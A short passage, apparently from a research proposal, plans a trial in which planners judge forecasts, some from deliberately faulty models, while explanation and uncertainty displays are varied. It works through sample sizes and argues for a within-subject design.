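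A trial could give planners several forecasts, some from models with a planted fault and a narrow interval, and vary separately whether they see explanations and uncertainty estimates. Having an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.27 standard deviations, as in Marusich and colleagues' experiment, takes about 215 people in each of two groups. Detecting an additional gain of the same size from combining the two takes about 430 in each of four groups, or some 1,700 in all. Recruiting that many planners would be hard, so a more practical design would have each planner judge many forecasts and see all four kinds of display in random order. Each planner's judgments could then be compared across displays, so differences between people wouldn't affect the comparison.
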